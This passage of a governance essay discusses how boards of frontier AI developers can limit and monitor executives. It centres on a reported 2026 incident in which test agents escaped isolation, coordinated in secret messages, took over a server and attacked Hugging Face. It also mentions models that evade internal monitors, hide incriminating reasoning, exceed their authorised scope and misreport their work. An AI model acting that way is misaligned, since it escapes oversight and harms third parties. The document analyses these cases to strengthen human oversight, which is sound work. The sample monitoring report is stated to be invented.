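A limit on outcomes avoids both problems. If a board forbids the company's models to enter other people's computers without permission, any such entry breaks the limit, regardless of which model did it or which control failed. The executive can choose any method that works. However, the board learns whether the limit held only after the event, and an executive who took a reckless gamble and got lucky has still complied. Limits on the probability of harm are meant to rule out such gambles, but they depend on risk estimates that nobody can yet make reliably.

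Most good limits will combine a broad rule that names an intolerable outcome, a capability threshold that triggers extra care, and a required condition that staff can check. OpenAI's framework does this. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, then lists capabilities that could lead to such harm and calls for safeguards. Its main weakness is the vague word "sufficiently" in the safeguard requirement.

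### From a broad ban to a rule on internet access

In *Organizational "means"*, the Carvers describe an Executive Limitation as "stop here and go no further". A board can test its wording against that standard by imagining the least welcome reading that a reasonable executive could defend. If the directors could not accept that reading, they add a narrower level. The following example is a draft for a frontier developer's board, tested against the events of July.

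**Level 1.** *The chief executive shall not cause or allow an unacceptable risk of severe harm.*

An executive could borrow OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and conclude that the rule doesn't cover testing models on isolated computers. A test that went wrong would be unlikely to cause that much harm. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code, caused far less. This reading is defensible, since it uses a published industry definition, but few boards would accept it because it permits their company's models to break into someone else's computers.

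**Level 2.** *The chief executive shall not allow a model in training, testing or internal use to enter computers outside the company without their owners' permission.*

This wording covers the July attack, but the executive might read "allow" as "knowingly permit". OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a flaw that nobody knew about, so an executive could say that staff had put the models in a sealed environment and that nobody had allowed anything. The board wants someone to prevent the next escape, but a rule that executives break only by knowingly permitting a break-in gives them little reason to look for flaws.

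**Level 3.** *The chief executive shall not allow anyone to train or test an unreleased model in an environment with a possible route to the internet.*

The limit now makes the executive responsible for a condition that exists before any harm, but the word "possible" is open to interpretation. An executive could defensibly argue that a route counts only if engineers know of it. An internal server that downloads software updates would not count, because the model has no permission to use it. The evidence would be a network diagram with no connection marked.

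The July breach shows why a board should refuse this, because at several points in its history someone could have said honestly that they knew of no open route to the internet. Not For Private Gain's account, drawn from OpenAI's disclosures, dates the first messages between supposedly isolated agents to 12 May. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations three days later, before the attack.

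**Level 4.** *The chief executive shall not allow training or testing of an unreleased model to start, continue or resume:*

- *while the model can contact any system that can itself reach the internet, whether or not it has permission to use that system;*
- *without evidence from the past 30 days that the company's strongest models tried to escape from the same environment and failed, in a trial that people outside the project ran; or*
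- *after an unexplained sign that a model has got around its isolation, until someone outside the project has found the cause and the chief executive has reported it to the board's safety committee.*

The first item provides the safety margin by barring the model from systems one step short of the internet. The second specifies the evidence needed and requires work to stop if that evidence is missing or out of date. The third makes a pause the default when something odd happens, and the team that wants to carry on does not decide whether to continue. Under this rule, the finding of 27 June would have halted the evaluation if staff had recognised it as a sign of escape.

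The rule is demanding but realistic, and OpenAI adopted similar practices after the breach. It cut its whole training cluster off from the internet, and it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. The rule also takes less work than it seems to, since one trial of an environment covers every model inside it. The other two items are needed because a trial that finds no escape route cannot prove that none exists, and a new model may be better at escaping than the models that tried before it.

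Executives can still choose whether to isolate the models with software or by unplugging cables, whether to run the escape trial for two days or two weeks, and who investigates an alarm. The board could accept any of these choices, so it should not make the limit more detailed. A ten-minute trial with little computing power would satisfy the limit's wording, but no reasonable person would call it evidence, so the directors could reject it without adding more detail.

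The rule deliberately leaves out internal use, because employees may need a model that can browse the web. The board would need a separate limit for that use. An executive who wanted live internet access for a particular test would have to ask the board to change the rule.

### Who has to prove what

Two safety limits with the same threshold can lead to opposite decisions when the evidence about a model is uncertain. Executives may proceed if the limit stops them only once someone shows that the model is dangerous, but they must wait if it requires someone to rule out the danger first. Both limits lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but the less anyone knows about a model, the more often they will differ.

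Let T be the threshold, and suppose testers estimate with 95% confidence that the true value is between L and U. The permissive rule stops the work only if L is above T, while the cautious rule stops it unless U is below T. If T lies between L and U, only the cautious rule stops the work.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research produced a case like this in November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's work. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate, and because the interval includes 2, nobody has shown or ruled out that the rate doubled.

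People who read the same wording came to different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, whose colleagues at METR did the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic had written more cautiously in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

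Zinner noted that the last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. The policy allows both, because its test counts a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. It also leaves the decision to Anthropic, which considers the threshold met "if we determine" that it is. Outsiders could not easily check that decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A board can and should demand the unredacted version when a threshold is this uncertain.

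A single policy can put the burden of proof on different people for different questions. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model before its competitors do and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. That puts the burden on the executives who want to continue. But the promise applies only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. If Anthropic cannot tell how far behind its rivals are, which must be common, the promise does not apply, and uncertainty is enough for an executive who wants to avoid a delay.

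OpenAI's framework has a similar split. Once the Safety Advisory Group finds that a model has reached a threshold, the group must be confident in the safeguards before recommending deployment. If it is unsure whether the model has reached the threshold, it can ask for deeper tests, but the framework does not expressly require work to wait for the results.

In practice, OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious than its written policy requires. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and it soon slowed training. It did not conclude that Astra had met the threshold until 1 September. A rule that required proof of danger would have required no action during those 25 days, whereas a rule that required OpenAI to rule out the danger would have stopped the work on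 7 August, whatever the chief executive preferred.

The objection to the cautious rule is that it may eventually stop everything. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If a company can never rule out a danger, a rule requiring it to do so is effectively a ban, and a board that wants a ban should say so openly.

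Anthropic's response at the time was a sensible compromise. It still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it no longer relied on that judgment alone. It published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

A board can write this into a limit by matching the burden of proof to the consequences of being wrong. Failure to rule out a danger could be enough to require isolation, closer monitoring or a report to directors, which delay work by days. A longer halt might require stronger evidence of danger. For steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, the executive should have to rule out the danger first, and should not proceed if the tests cannot do that.

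## Checking whether executives keep to the limits

A rule to stop a test after an unexplained sign of escape works only if somebody recognises the sign and reports it. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had such a sign in front of them and let the evaluation continue. No public record shows that any director heard about it before the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later.

A board can check whether executives are keeping to a limit by asking the chief executive, hiring an outsider, or sending its own directors to look.

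### The chief executive's report

The board decides how often it receives a monitoring report, which gives the chief executive's interpretation of a limit and the evidence of compliance. Oakland Community College's two-year gap between reports on students would be too long for a frontier developer, which can train several generations of models in that time. Quarterly reports would suit a safety limit better, with monthly figures for conditions that change quickly, such as which machines can reach the internet.

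An executive may conceal a breach, but even an honest executive can file a false report, because staff decide which problems are worth mentioning to their managers and the account gets shorter at every level. By the time it reaches the chief executive, it may describe an unexplained intrusion as a server fault that engineers fixed.

Reports can also make the important facts hard to find. Oakland Community College forbids its chief executive from giving the board information in an unnecessarily long or complex form, or mixing monitoring data with general news. AI developers' boards need the same rule. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is 37 pages long, and an outside analysis adds another 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Few part-time directors could read that much about every incident.

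**Breaches between reports.** Oakland requires the chief executive to report breaches outside the normal schedule but sets no deadline. A frontier developer's board should set one, perhaps 24 hours, running from when anyone responsible for the work first suspects a breach. If the deadline runs only from when the chief executive finds out, a chief executive who learns of a breach late has broken no rule and has little reason to make sure they are told sooner.

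### An examiner who works for the board

An outside examiner collects evidence independently, by reading logs, interviewing staff and running tests, and gives the board an opinion on whether the company kept to the limit. Financial auditors do similar work every year. For a safety limit, an annual examination is a sensible minimum, with another after any serious incident.

The examiner must work for the board in practice as well as in name. If executives choose the questions, they can steer even an honest examiner away from their own decisions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, for an independent analysis. Fortune reported that OpenAI limited the analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. That period suited a study of how the agents behaved, but it left out the advice of 27 June and most of the other decisions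 that allowed the attack.

OpenAI has since given outsiders much more access. In November it announced agreements with four organisations that will work inside the company, and ITPro described their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

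OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI said the work supports its commitments under the White House accord. But the agreements are with the company, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. For these assessments to serve the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as well, the committee would need to approve their scope and receive the findings unedited and at the same time as management.

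### Directors looking for themselves

Directors can watch a test in which models try to escape, read the log of alerts, or question the engineers who responded to them. Doing this once or twice a year is probably enough if they choose the date and give little notice.

The most useful exercise may be to pick past alerts at random and trace each one from the alarm to the decision. Because the selection is random, nobody can prepare those cases before the meeting. If staff had mishandled one alert in ten, a random sample of 10 would have a 65% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance.

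Directors may not recognise a mistake when they see it. The alert of 27 June did not alarm trained responders, and a director without technical help might well have agreed with them. Inspection can also become management if a director starts telling engineers to change a test.

### Internal audit and staff reports

Internal auditors are employees who test whether a company's controls work. They are there all year and know the systems, so they are more likely than an outsider to notice gradual decline. But executives can influence their pay and promotion, so companies usually have the head of internal audit report to a board committee. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not. Traditional auditors would also need colleagues with technical expertise, since few accountants can tell whether a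 model is properly isolated.

Staff who see a problem need a way to report it without going through the manager who caused it. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has required the largest developers to provide one since January 2026. Employees who work on the most serious safety risks can report anonymously, and the company must update them every month. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

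That is a useful minimum, but with a quarterly deadline, the company could have lawfully told the directors about a report filed on 27 June well after the attack. The law also covers only dangers that could lead to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who only found it odd that isolated agents were exchanging messages might not have thought the law applied. A board's own channel should accept less serious concerns and send them to the safety committee within days.

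### The legal minimum in Delaware

Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, and then to monitor it. The rule comes from *Caremark* (1996), in which stockholders sued the directors of a health care company for failing to prevent misconduct. US prosecutors accused the company of paying doctors to refer patients to it, and it pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, found little evidence against the directors and approved a settlement in which they paid nothing. It said directors would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

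Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors break it if they never set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. The court treated either failure as disloyalty rather than carelessness. That makes a case harder to prove, but a company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for disloyalty.

For years stockholders nearly always lost these cases. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. Listeria bacteria contaminated its products, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to the stockholders' complaint, managers knew of repeated positive tests for listeria but did not tell the board.

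The Supreme Court let the case against Blue Bell's directors proceed, rejecting their argument that it should be dismissed because the company followed food safety regulations and managers regularly briefed them on operations. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical". Yet the complaint alleged that no committee oversaw it, that managers had no duty to report on it, and that the board had no regular time to discuss it. The parties later settled for $60 million.

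The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Boeing's board had an audit committee that dealt with risk in general, but according to the complaint, no committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety. Managers occasionally mentioned safety to the board at their own discretion, and employees' warnings did not reach the directors. The court also found that the complaint supported a claim that directors had ignored the warning of the first crash. It let the case against the directors continue but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

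Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The company also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' safety concerns and to add a director with experience in aviation safety. Both this case and Blue Bell's ended in settlements, so no court finally decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warning signs to the people above them.

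These cases set a low standard. A board can have a mediocre reporting system without being liable, and stockholders can sue only once the company has suffered harm. OpenAI has a committee dedicated to safety, which Blue Bell and Boeing lacked. But the courts in both cases also asked whether managers were required to bring safety problems to the board, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC had such a requirement in the summer of 2026.

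### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

The OpenAI technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives the following dates.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What staff knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a message for other agents, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another | Nobody appears to have noticed |
| Around 26 May | Agents gained access to the internet | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and some forbidden internet access |
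| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm | Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation and found that agents were exchanging messages. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal server | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and brought a rebuilt version into use |
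| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | OpenAI had not yet recognised the importance of the agents' messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alarm | Investigators connected it to the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation |
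| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were involved | OpenAI continued to shut down related models until 29 July |

By 27 June, the responders had discovered that the agents were communicating. OpenAI acknowledged that more than a week later, on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They oversaw repairs to a server without knowing that the agents using it had been cooperating for weeks. The most important fact in the case had therefore not reached the managers directly responsible, let alone the chief executive or the board.

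A quarterly monitoring report would probably have repeated the same mistake. An honest executive writing a report due on 30 June could have stated that OpenAI kept its models isolated during testing, because nobody had told them otherwise. The mistake would have been corrected only if a rule had required the responders' finding to be passed up the chain of command, or if someone outside that chain had read the original alert.

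### How the accounts differ

OpenAI attributes the incident to what it calls a rare and unexpected combination of impossible test questions, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents into the effort. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner. It also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Because this is management's assessment of its own fix, a board should have someone else test it.

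OpenAI's critics put more weight on its decisions. Not For Private Gain, written by people from two advocacy groups, argues that OpenAI's own disclosures strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Not For Private Gain takes most of its dates from OpenAI, so it does not independently confirm the company's timeline.

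The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide details of all the incidents. No court has tested these claims. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

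METR and Redwood Research concentrated on the agents and found that about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR and Redwood thought they mainly wanted to understand how it was scored. This difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to discourage a model that wants to learn about the scoring.

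Who discovered OpenAI's involvement is also disputed. The complaint alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal alert on 19 July, and the two companies matched their evidence. Even in OpenAI's version, the company took a week from the end of the attack to find out that its own models were responsible.

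OpenAI's appeal to hindsight is more persuasive for May, when a few strange messages could have meant many things, than for 7 July. By then its staff had found that models under test had taken over an internal server. They took the technical flaw seriously and reported it to the software's developer, but testing resumed two days after they discovered the takeover. Someone with no stake in the evaluation should have had to approve the restart.

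### What reached the committee

On 24 July, within days of the discovery, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The technical report says that staff regularly briefed executive leadership during the response, and that the repairs went through OpenAI's usual safety governance, which includes the committee.

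Neither statement shows what the committee knew earlier. The public does not know whether anyone told its members about the internet access in May, the alert of 27 June or the takeover of the server, or whether they had any say in the restart. The public also does not know whether they chose the dates that METR and Redwood examined, or have seen a full list of the 80 incidents. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed. California's suit may produce some answers, because it names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board the committee belongs to.

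Since the incident, OpenAI has tightened its internal rules. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts go to someone on duty at any hour. If the teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This reverses the presumption that applied on 27 June. The company is also defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who may order a pause or approve a restart. But the published outline does not specify when someone must tell the directors.

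Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that in September OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing such incidents to the public and promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The committee should learn of incidents before the public does, under a rule that favours disclosure at least as strongly.

### Staff, money and access

A committee of part-time directors needs help to read thousands of alerts or judge a dispute between engineers. Financial audit committees are a good model. Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to let these committees appoint and oversee the outside auditor, hire lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense, and receive anonymous complaints about accounting. No federal law gives a safety committee the same powers.

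A safety committee would need a few full-time staff, at least one of whom should be able to read technical logs and decide which alerts the directors should see. It would need its own budget, so that the chief executive could not block an inquiry by refusing to pay for it. Its staff should be able to see incident records directly and interview employees without a manager present. The committee should also be able to hire specialists for questions its staff can't answer, and those specialists should not depend on the company for other work.

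Such staff could become a second management team, sending engineers conflicting requests. The board can prevent this by letting them see information and ask questions but not give orders. A few extra requests for information are a much smaller problem than a committee learning about an intrusion from the news.

**The SSC's resources.** Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not yet appointed a chief executive. The restructuring agreements require the company to give the Foundation staff and resources at no cost, under a contract that OpenAI has not published. The group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point.

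The finding does not prove that the SSC has no staff, since OpenAI could have assigned people to it without an announcement. But the careers of people on loan from OpenAI would depend on the executives they were checking. Testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also suggests that the Foundation does not see oversight as its main work. Asked whether it had staff for safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation needs people who can check the company's research, though he was right that it does not need its own research laboratory.

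If the committee relies on OpenAI's safety teams for information, management can change the committee's sources by reorganising those teams. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website, says OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Paul Christiano's arrival in September gave the committee another member with deep technical knowledge, but he too is a part-time director.

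The committee seems able to get answers when a release depends on them. Besides the two delays it formally requested, its requests for more data delayed other models, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it met no resistance. Executives have a strong reason to answer quickly before a launch, but much less during training and testing, when work continues while the committee waits.

### The annual mission report

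OpenAI promised the California Attorney General annual reports on its mission. It had not published the first by September 2026, and none is known to have appeared since. If the year runs from the restructuring, the first report was due by late October. There is therefore no known report to compare with the critics' account.

Not For Private Gain recommends that the report give specific figures for the SSC's budget and staff, so that readers can track them from year to year. It also recommends that OpenAI say when the committee used its powers and what it did after each incident.

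Anthropic has already published a comparable document, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). It assesses the company against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and closes with two pages of commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic still assesses itself, but the commentary gives readers the view of a body outside management. OpenAI could publish similar commentary from the SSC.

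### A sample monitoring report

The following report applies to the limit on training and testing drafted in the previous section. Its company, figures, dates and events are all invented.

**To:** The board's safety committee
**From:** The chief executive
**Period:** 1 July to 30 September 2027
**Limit:** The chief executive shall not allow anyone to train or test an unreleased model if the model can contact a system that can reach the internet, if no escape attempt has failed in the past 30 days, or if there has been an unexplained sign of escape.

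| Requirement | Interpretation and reason | Evidence (invented) | Chief executive's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with systems that can reach the internet | Covers indirect contact through any other machine, because models have used such routes before | Daily scans of 46 environments, 4,232 in all, found no forbidden connection. The scans detect only known kinds of route | Kept |
| A failed escape attempt in the past 30 days | An attempt lasts at least 48 hours and uses our strongest model, because shorter trials have missed flaws. Staff from outside the project run it | 44 environments had a current trial throughout. Two continued to run for 6 and 9 days after their trials expired | **Not kept.** I told the committee within 24 hours of learning of each lapse |
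| No work after an unexplained sign of escape | A sign is unexplained if on-call staff cannot account for it within 30 minutes, because a longer wait could let an escape continue | Of 212 alerts, staff explained 205 in time. The other 7 led to a pause. Work has resumed in 6 cases, after an outside investigation and a report to the committee | Kept |

Internal audit, which reports to the committee, independently re-examined 60 of the 205 explained alerts, chosen at random. It rejected the explanation for 2 of them. Work had continued in both cases.

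**Correction:** Since 20 September, an environment has shut down automatically when its trial expires.

The committee accepts all three interpretations as reasonable. It finds that the chief executive kept the first requirement and broke the second. It does not accept the finding on the third, because work continued after two signs appeared and staff had not properly explained them. Internal audit will examine the remaining 145 alerts and report directly to the committee by 31 October.

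## Reviewing releases and training runs without taking over management

A quarterly monitoring report shows a board whether executives kept to its limits, but it comes too late to stop them from releasing a dangerous model during that quarter. Directors could prevent this by approving each important release in advance, but Policy Governance discourages such approvals. If an approved release goes wrong, the chief executive can point out that the directors saw the same evidence and agreed, and the board would then be judging a decision it had helped to make.

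OpenAI has taken that risk by having its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) review individual models as well as oversee the company's general safety practices. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release.

### Arguments over approval

A written limit often cannot settle whether a particular model is safe enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and reasonable people could disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra's test results met that standard. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach and planted tempting targets in the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the targets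 in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

Somebody had to decide whether the better behaviour made up for the weaker monitoring. The executives had a commercial interest in the answer, which is a good reason to give directors a say. The decision was also partly irreversible, because withdrawing a model does not undo the attacks that people have already carried out with it.

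Besides blurring responsibility, approval relies on directors knowing about a model, but they learn about it mainly from the executives who want to release it and may not hear about it at all. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer contended that Sam Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. A governance expert testified that no board could accept such conduct if it had happened, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Courthouse News reported that former directors also said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes.

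Safety staff can correct a one-sided briefing, but only if they feel free to talk to directors. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them, three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied wrongdoing, and the letter gives only their side of the dispute. According to the letter, Balesni had been discussing industry-wide commitments on monitoring with board members, so some directors had heard from staff directly.

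The three also urged developers not to go ahead with anything that makes models harder to monitor while safety still depends on monitoring. Astra's release involved much the same trade-off. A committee briefed only by executives might not hear that argument until after it had decided.

Pressure to release a model also builds as the launch approaches. On 1 September, OpenAI officials told reporters on a conference call that Astra would be available "soon", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI released it two days later. A committee that first objected on 2 September would have been asking executives to reverse a public announcement, so its review needed to start well before then.

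### What OpenAI's committee is known to have decided

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

He testified at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for information before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and the company had not pushed back.

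This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings. Its requests for data may matter more than its two formal requests for delay, because they were more frequent and did not require directors to declare a model unsafe. But as Not For Private Gain noted, the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers. A two-day delay to finish paperwork would be very different from a two-month delay to rebuild a safeguard. The lack of resistance from executives is also hard to interpret. They may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays they could easily accept.

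Kolter testified before OpenAI made its most important decisions of the year. In August and September, OpenAI announced two training pauses, the release of Astra, and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra. It presented all four as the company's own decisions and did not mention the committee in its main posts on the August pause and the Astra launch.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the paused work task by task to decide what could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new security requirements. It did not say who judged those requirements strict enough.

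When OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed the safeguards were sufficient.

The SSC probably reviewed Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, because the company had promised to brief the committee on major releases. OpenAI's launch posts do not show whether the committee approved the model or merely declined to stop it.

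During the 11-day pause after the escape of 20 September, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The public does not know whether "we" included the committee.

**Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.** On 28 September, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds. In November, OpenAI cited the model as one it had held back because the model needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards, which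 leaves open a later release.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra supports reviewing models individually. OpenAI's framework has no capability threshold for misleading users about finished work, so a check against the thresholds alone could have missed the problem. But the decision is also evidence that executives can refuse a release themselves, even on the day before their annual developers' conference. OpenAI has not said that the committee played a part.

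### How Anthropic decides on a release

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases. The company's policy gives the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust no routine vote, but both must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument about rivals' models.

Even in that case, they vote on a report, which may cover several models. Reports can be up to six months apart, so a company that launched a model every two months could release three before the next report. Directors might not read a full account of a model's risks until customers had been using it for months. Directors and trustees can ask for information sooner, but only if they know a launch is coming.

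Anthropic often limits who gets a model first. Both it and OpenAI have released models to selected partners before offering them more widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. This would give a board a second chance to act. Executives could decide on the limited release themselves, then bring evidence from the first users to the directors before making the model widely available. Anthropic is not known to require that review.

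A limited release is less useful against theft of the model or dangers that appear only when millions of people use it. Its usefulness also depends on which partners get access, since a few banks testing their own networks may never try what a criminal would try right away.

### How much a part-time committee can review

OpenAI released at least six notable models between January and early November 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex in February, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month, and GPT-6 Cyber, dated 5 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. Six launches in a year is one every 61 days. Going by the version numbers, there also seem to have been a GPT-5.4 and a GPT-5.5, which would make eight launches, or one every 46 days.

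Four of the six launches came within nine weeks, and GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a fifth. A committee that met once a quarter could not have kept up, and the second training pause fell in the same nine weeks.

Suppose each member of the committee spent 150 hours a year on its work, which is about what directors of private companies spend on an entire board. If 100 of those hours went to releases, each member would have about 17 hours per launch in a year with six launches, or 12 or 13 in a year with eight. The remaining 50 hours would have to cover monitoring reports, incidents and changes to the rules.

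Five members would therefore have about 83 hours between them for each launch. Kolter testified at the trial that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), and a staff of that size does 83 hours of work in less than half an hour.

In 17 hours, directors could read the advisory group's recommendation and any dissent, study the results closest to a threshold, question the staff who ran the tests, and hear from an outside assessor. They would not have time to repeat the tests or look for dangers the staff had missed. They would do better to find the one or two judgments on which the release depends and examine those closely. For Astra, one of those judgments would have been whether OpenAI could safely accept a model that was harder to monitor.

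Full-time staff could help with the reading, but the members would still have to make the decisions themselves. Every additional kind of approval would leave them less time for each decision.

### One borderline model under five designs

A board has several options between approving every release and approving none. In an invented example, a company starts training a model on 1 March and plans to give employees access from 1 June and to release it on 1 September. The board has forbidden executives to release any model that "reaches" a 50% success rate in a simulated cyberattack.

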